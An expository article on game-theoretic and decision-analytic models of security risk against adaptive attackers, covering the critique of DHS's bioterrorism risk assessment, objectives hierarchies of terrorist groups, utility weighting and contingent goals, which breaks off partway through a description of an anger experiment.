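# Game models of security risk against attackers whose goals can change

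## Why an attacker cannot be treated as a random hazard

Attacker-defender games are mathematical models of a contest between a defender, who protects a set of targets, and an attacker, who wants to harm them. The defender divides limited protection (guards, barriers, inspections, security software) among the targets, and the attacker chooses whether, where and how hard to strike. Analysts use the models to estimate losses and to compare ways to spend a security budget. Most of the literature concerns terrorism, and *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* presents this older work as the foundation for the newer work on cyber security.

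The games borrow from, and compete with, an established method for assessing risk that engineers built for accidents and natural disasters. That method has problems when the danger comes from someone who can watch what the defender does. After the United States government used it to rank the risks of terrorist attack, people in the country argued publicly between 2008 and 2010 about how serious these problems were and what should replace the method.

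### Risk as a product of three numbers

*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes risk as uncertain scenarios that could have negative outcomes. This includes a patient under anaesthesia, a spacecraft whose heat shield may fail and a network under cyberattack. Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) quantifies such scenarios. The analyst breaks a scenario into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities together and by the size of the loss. An event tree is a diagram of all the chains that branch out from one starting event.

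For terrorism the chain is usually short. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, give the common formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the threat, the probability of a certain kind of attack. P(S | A) is the vulnerability, the probability that the attack succeeds if it takes place. C is the consequence, the loss from a successful attack, in lives, money or some other unit. The product is an expected loss, which an analyst can compare with the expected loss from any other hazard. The small ranking below uses invented figures.

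| Hazard | Threat (per year) | Vulnerability | Consequence (million dollars) | Risk (million dollars per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an airport | 0.10 | 0.5 | 200 | 10.0 |
| Flood at a power station | 0.05 | 0.4 | 250 | 5.0 |
| Attack on a port | 0.04 | 0.6 | 150 | 3.6 |

The airport ranks first. Suppose new barriers would cut the airport's vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1, and a higher wall at the power station would cost the same and cut the chance of flooding there from 0.4 to 0.1. The calculated savings are 8 million dollars a year for the barriers and 3.75 million for the wall, so the defender buys the barriers.

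Building the wall would not have changed how often the river rises, but people planning to attack the airport can see the barriers and choose another target. If all of them turn to the port, the threat there rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the port's risk from 3.6 million to 12.6 million. The total risk from attacks falls only from 13.6 million to 12.6 million. In that case, the barriers reduce the risk by 1 million a year instead of the calculated 8 million, and the wall would have been the better purchase.

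Displacement may be only partial. If a fraction f of the airport's attackers move to the port and the rest carry on, the saving is 8 − 7f million, and the wall becomes the better choice once f exceeds about 0.6. Some attackers may also give up, in which case the formula understates the benefit. If everyone who planned to attack the airport gives up, the barriers save the full 10 million. A threat estimate that stays fixed while the defences change can therefore be wrong in either direction, and the analyst cannot tell which from the formula. People who play the defender in laboratory games have the same difficulty. *Security under Uncertainty* tested them against preprogrammed opponents and found that adaptive attackers were harder to face than random ones.

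### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory includes the attacker's choice in the calculation. A game has players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for every combination of actions. In the airport and port example, suppose the defender has money to harden only one. Hardening the airport cuts its vulnerability to 0.1, as before, and hardening the port cuts the port's to 0.2. The table gives the defender's expected loss from one attack, in millions of dollars.

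| | Attack on the airport | Attack on the port |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender hardens the airport** | 20 | 90 |
| **Defender hardens the port** | 100 | 30 |

If the attacker wants to make this loss as large as possible, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses. A player's best response is the action that serves that player best against a given action by the other. If the defender hardens the airport, the attacker's best response is to attack the port. The defender's best response to that is to harden the port, but then the attacker's best response is to attack the airport, and the cycle repeats without end.

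A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, but there is one if the players can randomise, which is called using a mixed strategy. If the defender hardens each site with probability one half, an attack on either costs 60 million on average, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one. If the attacker chooses the airport with probability three sevenths, the defender cannot get the average loss below 60 million either. Banks and Anderson state the minimax theorem in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, by which every two-player game of strict opposition with a finite table has such an equilibrium, in pure or mixed strategies.

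The coin toss helps only if the attacker cannot see the result. That may be true of a patrol schedule but is unlikely for a concrete barrier. When the defender commits first and the attacker observes and responds, the model is a Stackelberg game. In this example, a defender whose choice is visible hardens the airport, because the attacker then strikes the port for a loss of 90, while the alternative leads to a loss of 100. Visibility therefore raises the expected loss from 60 to 90.

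Banks and Anderson call the zero-sum assumption "at best an approximation" for terrorism, since the two sides are likely to value wins and losses differently. If the attacker cares about the airport as a symbol and has no interest in ports, the defender's coin toss still limits the average loss to 60 million. It does so whatever the attacker wants, which is the attraction of planning for the worst case. But a defender who knew the attacker's goal would harden the airport every time and lose only 20 million, so not knowing it costs 40 million per attack in this example. If the defender hardens the airport every time but the attacker just wants to do damage, the loss is 90 million, which is 30 million more than with the coin toss.

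### The bioterrorism assessment and its critics

A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of the threat from biological weapons every two years, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. DHS used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), modeled on nuclear reactor safety studies. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the event tree, which had 17 stages, from a group's decision to begin to detection and response. Some stages represented random events and others represented choices by the attacker or the defender, and DHS assigned probabilities to all of them in the same way, by asking experts. For each of 28 biological agents, the tree could in theory hold 350 million paths, based on as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities. The main product was a ranking of the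 agents by expected deaths.

DHS asked the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the government, to review the method. The committee's 2008 report criticized it harshly, mainly because the tree represented an adversary's decisions as if they were storms or equipment failures. The committee wrote that the probability of a goal-directed opponent picking a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the DHS tree, the probability of an attacker's choice did not depend on how much damage the choice would do. The committee also objected to how the assessment handled repeated attacks, since every assumption and parameter in the model would change after the first attack.

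The committee also found faults unrelated to strategy, including mathematical errors and more detail in the models than any data could support. DHS had rescaled its results so that the risks summed to one, but had not published the scaling constant. Readers could therefore see which risks were larger but could not compare any of them with the cost of a countermeasure. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected these deficiencies.

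Five members restated the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that the method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and the product would have made the risk look insignificant. This is the weakest part of their argument. Any single path through a large tree has a small probability, which is harmless as long as the analyst adds the paths up. The error comes from holding the probabilities fixed when the defences or the stakes change, as in the airport example.

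The committee proposed three replacements, each of which computes the attacker's choice from the attacker's objective. The most modest keeps the event tree and changes the nodes at which the attacker decides. A random node averages over its branches, whereas a decision node takes the branch with the largest expected damage. In the example of the airport and the port, the threat figures in the first table put five in seven attacks on the airport. Before the airport has barriers, a random node gives an average loss of 97 million dollars per attack and a decision node gives the maximum of 100 million, so the results are close. Once the barriers are in place, the average is 40 million and the maximum is 90 million. The two treatments therefore diverge when the analyst uses the tree to evaluate a defence, which is its purpose.

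A more ambitious proposal has three levels. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a defender who chooses a visible set of investments d, an attacker who sees them and chooses an attack a, and a defender who then limits the harm by an effort m, using only what the investments have already put in place. In symbols the problem is

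min over d, max over a, min over m, of [ damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m) ]

where damage(d, a) is the expected loss before any response and mitigation(d, a, m) is the part that the response prevents. Budgets and technical limits constrain both sides. The committee called this a very conservative model, because the defender prepares for the worst attack available. It justified the zero-sum form by pointing to a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that this group wanted to maximise the damage that the United States wanted to minimise. It allowed that other groups might have other priorities, and reasoned that a defender who has prepared for the worst case only gains if the attacker is after something else.

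Banks and Anderson made the remaining proposal, which is to draw the uncertain payoffs at random many times and solve the game for each draw. They compared four defence programmes, ranging from modest to very extensive, in 100 simulated payoff tables. Under the minimax rule, which guards against the most damaging attack, the most extensive programme was best 41 times and the most modest 9 times. When they chose by expected loss instead, using assumed attack probabilities that included a 95 per cent chance of no attack under the modest programme, that programme was best 96 times. The payoffs were rough, unvalidated estimates, so the results are not policy advice. Still, the same cost estimates supported opposite decisions, depending on whether the analyst assigned probabilities to attacks or assumed the worst.

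### Hazard and decision maker compared

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) extends the comparison with a model that follows the order of events. The defender decides on investments before an attack, the attacker decides how to proceed, and the defender acts again afterwards. Between these decisions are uncertainties that neither side controls: whether the attacker manages to carry out the attack, whether the defender detects it, and how large the consequences are. The model assigns probabilities to these chance events, as in PRA, and treats only the players' choices as decisions. An analyst can solve it without new investments to get a baseline risk, then with them to see how far the risk falls.

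The study then analysed one illustrative problem in two ways, treating the adversary as an uncertain hazard in one analysis and as a decision maker in the other. Parnell reported in Newswise's announcement of the study, *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, that the ranking of the risks changed and that treating the adversary as a hazard underestimated the risk.

The underestimate follows almost entirely from arithmetic. An average over several options cannot exceed the largest of them, so if both treatments use the same consequences and the attacker wants what the defender fears, an attacker modelled as a decision maker always comes out at least as dangerous as one modelled as a random hazard. The change in ranking is more informative because it could alter where money is spent. The illustration establishes that the choice of treatment can change the advice, but it uses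 notional data, so it does not show how large the change would be in practice. It also cannot establish that real attackers behave like maximisers.

### The defence of probabilities

Ezell and colleagues replied to the committee the same year in the same journal, *Risk Analysis*. Without disputing that terrorists adapt, they argued that estimates of attack probability remain useful, that event trees remain a good way to divide a very large set of scenarios, and that the committee's alternatives have their own limits.

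Ezell and colleagues defended putting numbers on intelligence about terrorists, which is commonly said to be too patchy for that. They argued that governments act on such intelligence anyway, and that describing it in words works worse than using numbers. Their example is an American intelligence estimate of 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department took the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the others who had written the estimate what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against. Ezell and colleagues added that experts who are reluctant to give an absolute probability can often still judge which of two attacks is more likely.

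They answered the complaint that attack probabilities shift when defences change by saying that every probability is conditional on something. An analyst can estimate the probabilities given present defences and intentions, then estimate them again when a new defence comes in. They cited work on protecting airliners in which analysts judged that a countermeasure would deter attackers as well as stop them. They also warned against assuming too much adaptation, because a defender seldom knows whether an adversary has noticed a new measure or changed plans in response. They would therefore show decision makers the baseline and revised estimates side by side.

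The two camps disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests, because both accept that P(A) depends on what the defender does. They differ over how to estimate that dependence. Ezell and colleagues would ask experts, which brings in what the intelligence services know about a particular group. But with 20 sites that the defender could harden, there are more than a million possible sets of defences, and no panel can estimate new probabilities for each. A game model calculates the attacker's response to every set from a single statement of the attacker's goals. If that statement is wrong, the error affects every answer, and the problem is worse if the attacker can guess the defender's ranking and act on it.

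Later work has sought a compromise between the two approaches. In the method of von Winterfeldt and Garcia (2016), the defender maximises expected utility, as in a game, but the attacker need not. Instead, the analyst sets the probabilities of attack to reflect the defender's limited knowledge of the attacker's motives. In cyber security, *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) covers both probabilistic and strategic risk assessment, separately, in its account of how to protect mobile networks.

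### What most of the models assume

*A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles published between 2005 and 2021, on applications such as infrastructure protection, inspection and screening, and patrolling. Most of the articles assume perfect rationality, risk neutrality and complete information.

Perfect rationality means that the attacker always finds and takes the best available option. Risk neutrality means that the attacker cares only about the average result. In the first table, the expected damage per attack is 100 million dollars at an unprotected airport and 90 million at the port, so a risk-neutral attacker prefers the airport. A small group that cannot risk a failure might well prefer the port, where the chance of success is 0.6, compared with 0.5 at the airport. Complete information means that each side knows the other's options and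 payoffs. This is a strong assumption for the defender, because it requires knowing what the attacker is trying to achieve, which intelligence services spend most of their effort trying to find out.

Hunt and Zhuang found that researchers are beginning to relax all three assumptions, but this creates new difficulties. A model in which the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs needs new assumptions about the form of that uncertainty, and a model that includes attitudes to risk may become too hard to solve. The models also need more testing. According to the University at Buffalo (2023), Hunt and Zhuang want future work to involve subject-matter experts and try the models in real-world scenarios.

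Most of the 127 articles arrive at closed-form solutions, meaning formulas one can write down without a computer search. These solutions depend on convenient mathematical forms, which authors often call linear. "Linear" has several meanings here, and can refer to linear programming, a technique for finding the best value of a straight-line function under straight-line constraints. The defender's coin toss is a problem of this kind and doesn't involve time. If p is the probability of hardening the airport, the problem is to find the smallest loss v for which both 100 − 80p ≤ v and 30 + 60p ≤ v. The answer is p = 0.5 and v = 60.

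A linear-state game unfolds over time. Its state is a quantity through which the past affects the future, such as the strength x of an attacking organisation. Payoffs and the growth of x are linear in x, and no term multiplies x by a player's effort, although the cost of effort may be nonlinear. One more unit of strength therefore does the same harm to the defender whether the organisation is weak or powerful.

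In a linear-quadratic game, the state again changes linearly with its current level and both players' efforts, but the payoffs include squared terms such as x². Doubling the organisation's strength therefore quadruples that part of the defender's loss, and the best effort at any time generally depends on how strong the organisation is then.

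## How an attacker's objectives are identified and scored

To build a game model, an analyst first has to state what the attacker wants. *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can depend on this. In its example, which uses notional figures, sniffer dogs at an airport checkpoint cut the expected loss from attacks from 44.3 million dollars a year to 8.6 million. The dogs intercept more attacks and also lead attackers to choose a different attack or none. The loss would fall to 18.8 million if the dogs only intercepted more attacks, and to 16.1 million if they only changed the attackers' choices. Analysts can use data on the dogs to estimate how many attacks they stop, but estimating how attackers respond requires knowing the attackers' preferences, their attitude to risk and the trade-offs they would accept.

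Decision analysts usually identify a decision-maker's objectives by interviewing that person, then turn the answers into a value model. *A Value Model for Evaluating Homeland Security Decisions* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2011) builds one for the defender from a set of objectives, a measure for each objective, a utility function and the trade-offs among the objectives. *Modeling Values for Anti-Terrorism Analysis* (Keeney, 2007) had already outlined how to build such a model for a terrorist organisation as well. Terrorist leaders do not give interviews to decision analysts, so the information for their value model has to come from other sources.

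### From statements to a hierarchy

Gregory Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, drew al-Qaeda's values from the group's own writings and spoken statements and sorted them into three kinds of objective. Strategic objectives guide all of an organisation's decisions, fundamental objectives are the ends that matter in a particular kind of decision, and means objectives are steps towards the other two. An analyst can usually tell them apart by repeatedly asking why something matters. For example, a group may want revenue to pay fighters, and fighters to hold territory. An objective is strategic when the only answer left is that the group exists to achieve it. Keeney and von Winterfeldt linked al-Qaeda's objectives in a means-ends network, a diagram of which objectives serve which others.

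Separating an attacker's means from its higher objectives prevents double counting. An analyst who scores an attack both for the money it raises and for the territory that money will buy counts the same benefit twice. The separation also helps with forecasting, because a group changes its means to suit its resources and surroundings, while its higher objectives are more stable.

Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John applied the method to the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State of Iraq*. An earlier version, written with Ali Abbas, is a chapter in *Multi-Method Assessment of ISIL* (Nagata, Abbas and colleagues, 2014), a collection of studies that a US special operations command requested. The team marked every mention of a value, goal, grievance or desired end state in transcripts from 59 subject-matter experts, about 270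 statements in all. They sorted these into a hierarchy, with strategic objectives at the top, fundamental objectives below them and means at the bottom. They separately built a second hierarchy from leaders' speeches, ISIL's internet postings and press articles, then merged the two.

The analysis identified four strategic objectives for the leaders: to establish a caliphate in Iraq and the Levant, to control and govern it, to expand Islam and sharia law worldwide, and to recreate the power and glory of Sunni Islam. The experts' views on these largely matched the public material, although the public material emphasised governing more. The public material also included several means that the experts had not mentioned, related to military strength and radicalising followers. Only one objective came from the experts alone.

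The team analysed ISIL's followers separately, and grouped their objectives under humanitarian, religious and personal fulfilment. The sources differed much more on these objectives. The experts never mentioned humanitarian ones, such as ending the war in Syria, and few mentioned personal ones, such as self-esteem, money or belonging to a brotherhood. Most of the humanitarian and personal objectives came from the internet. The team suggested that observers may be unwilling to credit people they regard as evil with any good will. Separating leaders from followers matters because modelling which target the group will strike requires the leaders' objectives, while modelling how fast it recruits requires the followers'. In the journal version, the team concluded that the two sets of objectives were closely aligned.

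### Three organisations compared

Rosoff and von Winterfeldt produced a third objectives hierarchy, for Hezbollah, and *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* (2020) compares it with those for al-Qaeda and ISIL. All three organisations want to destroy Israel, expel Western powers from the Middle East and become a leader of the Islamic world. They also have many objectives beyond killing and terrorising people, which a model that scores attacks by deaths alone would leave out.

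ISIL and Hezbollah want to hold territory, while al-Qaeda's objectives centre on large-scale attacks in the West. The caliphate in Iraq and Syria and the restoration of Sunni power are specific to ISIL. Only Hezbollah aims to establish a Palestinian state and to keep the support of Iran and Syria. Its reliance on that support could affect how a defender tries to deter it, since a group that depends on a government may avoid attacks that would embarrass that government. According to the comparison, al-Qaeda and ISIL have also recently shifted towards supporting small-scale attacks in the West, so a hierarchy of objectives can go out of date.

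Groups that share an objective may not give it equal importance. The comparison lists the destruction of Israel among ISIL's objectives, but in the 2014 chapter the team had found little support from experts or public sources for objectives related to attacking Israel. The team could not assess the relative importance of any of ISIL's objectives, and the experts seemed to disagree about whether ISIL cared more about controlling its region or expanding worldwide. The team left the weights and any check against ISIL's past actions to future work. Without weights, a hierarchy cannot predict which of two attacks a group will choose if each serves a different objective.

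### Measures, weights and the additive formula

To score an attack, the analyst needs a measure for each objective. *In The Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam, 2014), a doctoral thesis on modelling terrorists' preferences, measures revenge by casualties and economic damage, and renown by media coverage and the number of supporters. The choice of measure can reverse how attacks rank. The anthrax letters of 2001 score low on lives lost because they killed five people, but they caused panic across the United States and cost about a billion dollars. The right measure depends on how a group expects violence to help it. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007) considers several hypotheses about al-Qaeda. One is that it wants to frighten the United States into changing its policies, which would make casualties a natural measure. Another is that it wants to weaken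 the American economy, which would suggest measuring financial loss.

The most common way to combine the measures is the additive multi-attribute utility:

U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

Here a is an option open to the attacker, uₖ(a) is its score on objective k, and wₖ is the weight of that objective. The worst result on each objective scores 0, the best scores 100, and the weights add up to one. Scores need not rise linearly. If an attacker values a guaranteed $30 million of damage the same as a coin toss between no damage and $100 million, then $30 million scores 50, and the attacker is risk-averse.

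Analysts often set the weights by comparing swings, where a swing is the attacker's gain from moving an objective from its worst result to its best. They give the most valuable swing 100 points and rate the others against it. If damage gets 100 points, saving resources 46 and media attention 32, dividing each by the total of 178 gives weights of 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. Each weight depends on the range of its measure, so if a new defence reduces the largest possible damage and the analyst redraws the scale to match, the weight on damage has to fall too.

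In the earlier airport and port example, after the defender has hardened the airport, an attack there causes an expected loss of 20 million dollars and an attack on the port causes 90 million. The other scores below are invented. The last two columns give the attacker's utilities, first with a weight of 0.18 on media attention, then with a weight of 0.41 and the other two weights reduced in proportion.

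| Option | Damage | Media attention | Resources saved | Utility (media 0.18) | Utility (media 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the airport | 22 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Attack the port | 100 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 44 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 100 | 26 | 19 |

The attacker moves to the port at the lower weight but strikes the airport, despite the barriers, at the higher one. In the second case, a defender who spends the next part of the budget on the port protects the wrong place. The attacker's choice changes at a weight of about 0.37.

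Adding the scores is correct only if the attacker's preferences meet a condition called additive independence, which Sri Bhashyam explains with two lotteries. In one, a coin toss gives the attacker either the best result on both damage and publicity or the worst on both. In the other, the toss decides which objective gets the best result and which gets the worst. Both lotteries give a one-half chance of the best result on each objective, and additive independence requires the attacker to be indifferent between them.

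The reason is simple arithmetic. Let the worst result on both objectives be worth 0 and the best on both be worth 1. Let w₁ be the value of the best damage with the worst publicity, and w₂ the value of the reverse. The all-or-nothing lottery is worth ½ and the mixed lottery is worth ½(w₁ + w₂), so they are equal only if w₁ + w₂ = 1. An attacker who sees little point in damage that nobody hears about would prefer all or nothing. In that case w₁ + w₂ is less than 1, and the analyst needs an extra term for the two successes together:

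U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)u₁u₂

with scores that now run from 0 to 1. For an attacker who would be satisfied with either kind of success, the extra term is negative.

Both formulas also let a gain on one objective offset a loss on another, so a large enough loss will always make an attack unattractive. Scott Atran and colleagues dispute this in another chapter of Nagata and colleagues' collection. Drawing on preliminary studies of ISIL volunteers and Kurdish front-line fighters and on earlier research on sacred values, they argue that imposing greater losses on groups committed to such values will probably fail and may backfire. If they are right, no finite weight describes how such a group values its cause.

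*Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2012) lets the weights on an attacker's objectives change with events, while *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (Levine, 2012) treats them as uncertain. *The Decision Calculus of Terrorist Leaders* infers the priorities of al-Qaeda, Hamas and Hezbollah leaders from 23 of their decisions.

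### Propaganda and hidden aims

The main objection to these methods is that the evidence comes from people with reasons to mislead, and outsiders set the weights. Leaders choose the themes of their public statements to attract recruits and money. Levitt (2009), in *Israel as an al-Qaeda Target*, says the Palestinian cause is a powerful recruitment and fundraising tool for al-Qaeda, and finds that the group has made few attacks on Israeli and Jewish targets despite its rhetoric about Israel. The full text of the article, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Israel as an al Qaida Target*, cites Osama bin Laden's 1996 declaration of war, which appealed to Muslims on behalf of the Palestinians but focused on the United States. An analyst who set weights by counting statements would probably rate Israel too highly. The attack record is not conclusive either, because a group may rarely attack a target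 that is hard to reach, even if it values that target highly.

Groups may also have aims that they never state. Sri Bhashyam takes a list of such aims from the political scientist Max Abrahms, who argues that terrorist organisations often put their own survival ahead of their political cause. They reject settlements that offer large concessions, carry out anonymous attacks that cannot win concessions, and try to destroy rivals who share their ideology. A model built from manifestos would omit this objective and would predict wrongly when survival and the cause conflict.

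A well-informed observer might list an attacker's objectives more completely than the attacker would. Earlier research found that people asked directly about their own decisions may leave out almost half of the objectives that matter to them. An observer can also draw on the views of many members of a group instead of one.

### A test against the groups' own representatives

In *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries* (PSAM 12, 2014), John and Rosoff tested whether outsiders can model an adversary's objectives. They knew of no earlier published test. Terrorists were not available, so they chose two animal rights organisations that use civil disobedience. For each one, a research assistant studied published writings and websites, without contacting the organisation, and built a utility model on its behalf. John and Rosoff compared these proxy models with the judgements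 of one representative from each organisation.

One organisation campaigned mainly to change public attitudes to eating animals. One of the researchers interviewed an employee and used the answers to build a model separate from the assistant's, so the two models could differ in every respect. The assistant listed ten fundamental objectives and the employee six, but they covered much the same concerns. For the four types of campaign that appeared in both models, the correlation between the two sets of utilities was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Undercover investigations came first in the assistant's model and a close second in the employee's. However, the assistant rated print advertisements and campaigns against companies highly, while the employee rated both low.

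The other organisation campaigned against illegal killing of animals. Its representative had less freedom to disagree, because John and Rosoff gave him the assistant's objectives, measures and list of seven campaigns, along with 77 scores for how well each campaign did on each measure. He supplied only his own weights and attitudes to risk. His weights correlated with the assistant's at 0.59, and the resulting utilities correlated at 0.58. Both models ranked the campaign for whales in the Antarctic first, but their rankings of the other six had little in common.

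John and Rosoff call this moderate to strong agreement, which is generous because none of the three correlations passes the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. With so few items to compare, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 for the four campaigns, about 0.75 for the seven utilities and about 0.60 for the eleven weights. The lowest correlation is the most discouraging, since both sides had used the same 77 scores. John and Rosoff acknowledge that one representative may not speak for a whole organisation, and that the assistant's model could be closer to the average view. The organisations were also legal and had people willing to talk, so analysts may be able to learn less about a clandestine group than these results suggest.

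Both representatives cared far more about media attention than the assistants had guessed. The first organisation's representative gave it a weight of 41 per cent, while the assistant gave it 18 per cent. For the second organisation, the assistant gave the most weight to reducing illegal kills, but the representative gave the most to media attention. John and Rosoff asked both representatives whether publicity was just a means to something else, and both insisted that it was an end in itself. The organisations' publications had instead emphasised their core mission, unsurprisingly, since few campaigners say publicly that they want attention.

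The assistants therefore found most of the objectives but misjudged the weight of one that the organisations had reason to play down. The weights of 0.18 and 0.41 in the airport example come from this result, and the difference between them was enough to change the attacker's target. John and Rosoff advise analysts to look for hidden objectives and for stated ones that should be given more weight. Two campaigning organisations are too few to establish how much weight to add, but an analyst can at least report the weight at which the attacker's preferred target would change.

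## Goals and choices that change with events and information

In the airport example, the attacker's target depended on the weight it gave to an objective, which outsiders had misjudged. An analyst who gets that weight right may still be wrong a year later, because events can change it. A group may care more about showing that it still exists just after losing its leaders, or more about revenge after an air raid. An objective whose weight depends on events is called a contingent goal.

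Attackers also change targets because they have learned something, even when their goals stay the same. A group that finds out its preferred plan would fail may turn to another. This is an information-contingent choice. Changing goals and new information can leave the same pattern in a record of attacks, but they call for different responses. The defender can try to avoid provoking the attacker if events are changing its goals, or try to limit what the attacker finds out if new information is changing its choice.

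### How a change in weights changes the target

Suppose an attacker has two objectives, publicity and the survival of its organisation. Target 1 scores 0.9 on publicity and 0.2 on survival, because an attack there would make headlines but bring heavy reprisals. Target 2 scores 0.4 on publicity and 0.8 on survival. If w is the weight on publicity and 1 − w the weight on survival, the additive formula gives

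U(target 1) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

U(target 2) = 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.4w

The attacker prefers target 2 when the publicity weight w is 0.4 (a utility of 0.64 versus 0.48) and target 1 when w is 0.7 (0.69 versus 0.52). The two utilities are equal when 1.1w = 0.6, so the attacker switches targets at a weight of about 0.545.

Below that threshold, events can change the attacker's priorities without any visible effect. Suppose the attacker starts by giving survival 60 points and publicity 40. If survival stays at 60, the attacker switches from target 2 to target 1 when publicity reaches 72. A major event that raises publicity to 70 doesn't change the target, but a minor event that then adds 5 points does. An observer who saw only the attacks would probably attribute the switch to the minor event.

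### From an event to a new choice

In *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents*, Sri Bhashyam and Gilberto Montibeller describe how events could change the weights. A triggering event changes the attacker's environment, which changes the attacker's priorities and may in turn change the choice of attack. The environment affects priorities through what psychologists call visceral factors, such as anger, fear and hunger, which push people towards whatever would relieve the feeling.

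The attacker in their illustration wants revenge, renown, a reaction from its opponent, and low operating costs. Deaths on its own side increase the desire for revenge. The capture or killing of members increases the desire for renown, and Western involvement in the Middle East increases the desire for a reaction. A system dynamics model, which tracks quantities that build up and drain away like water in a tank, follows these desires along with recruitment and government action against the group. For revenge, the equations amount to

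effect of deaths = ln(deaths × sensitivity)

change in desire = desire × (effect of deaths − 1) ÷ adjustment time

where ln is the natural logarithm, the sensitivity measures how strongly the group reacts to deaths, and the adjustment time is how long it takes to react. The analyst converts the desires into weights in the same way as swing ratings, and the additive formula then ranks the possible attacks again.

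Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller chose the logarithm so that each further death would add less to the desire for revenge, but the equations have some odd consequences. The desire grows only if deaths times sensitivity exceeds about 2.7, and shrinks if the product is lower. With an invented sensitivity of 0.1, 20 deaths would make the desire fall, 40 would make it grow by 39 per cent of its current level per adjustment time, and 80 would make it grow by 108 per cent, nearly three times as fast. If there are no deaths, the logarithm is undefined.

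The illustration also leaves little room for anger to make a group more willing to bear costs. Making no attack scores 100 on low costs and zero on everything else. Its utility stays constant throughout the simulation, so the weight on low costs must also stay constant, and events only redistribute the remaining weight among revenge, renown and reaction. This limits how events can change the attacker's choice between two of the attacks. One scores 60 on revenge, 75 on renown, 60 on reaction and 30 on low costs, and a cheaper one scores 20, 40, 40 and 80. If the weight on low costs is below about 0.29, the attacker prefers the costlier attack whatever the other weights are, and above about 0.44 it always prefers the cheaper one. Events can change the choice only if the weight on low costs is between those two values.

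Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller applied the model to Libya in the period before the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. American air strikes on Libya in April 1986 had caused dozens of casualties and killed Muammar Gaddafi's adopted daughter. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggested counting her death as more than one death, to reflect how Gaddafi and the Libyan population would have felt it. They assumed values for the initial desires and the sensitivities, which they noted an analyst would need to get from experts. In the simulation, the weights at first change without affecting the preferred kind of attack, and later change enough to reorder the options. The researchers read the early pattern as a sign that the attacker would repeat the same kind of attack on a larger scale, and thought Libya had done so.

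This example illustrates the model but does not test it, because the researchers knew what had happened and chose the inputs. They write that the framework "does not make any descriptive claims" and only works out what a rational attacker with changing priorities would prefer. The timing also fits poorly with a passing emotion, since the bombing came more than two and a half years after the air strikes. A long adjustment time could reproduce the delay, but anger that lasts for years is closer to a settled policy.

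To keep the calculation simple, the model also treats the organisation as one person with a fixed attitude to risk, and assumes that preferences among outcomes in one period do not depend on other periods. The attacker therefore reacts to the present without planning for the future. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller defend this by citing evidence that people feeling strong emotion discount the future. A defender can still use the model to compare policies. For example, the defender can lower the score of one kind of attack to represent better protection, then see which attack replaces it and whether an event that changes the weights would change that result.

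### The anger experiment

Sri Bhashyam tested whether anger changes the weights people give their objectives in an experiment at the London School of Economics. The participants were 76 students on a summer course in judgement and decision making, 59 of whom were included in the analysis. Each student read one of three randomly assigned stories about running a family business with an old family friend while bidding for a valuable partnership. In the neutral story, nothing goes wrong. In the anger story, the friend has sold trade secrets to the firm's biggest competitor, and in the fear story, the friend is under arrest on unrelated charges. The students then compared swings to weight three objectives: revenge (damage to a rival), reputation and business success.

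The anger story raised self-reported anger from 1.0 to 3.5 on a six-point scale, but readers of the fear story ended up no more afraid than readers of the neutral one. The table gives the average weights for the two groups that Sri Bhashyam then compared.

| Objective | Neutral story (23 students) | Anger story (18 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | 15% | 21% |
| Reputation | 39% | 40% |
| Success | 45% | 40% |

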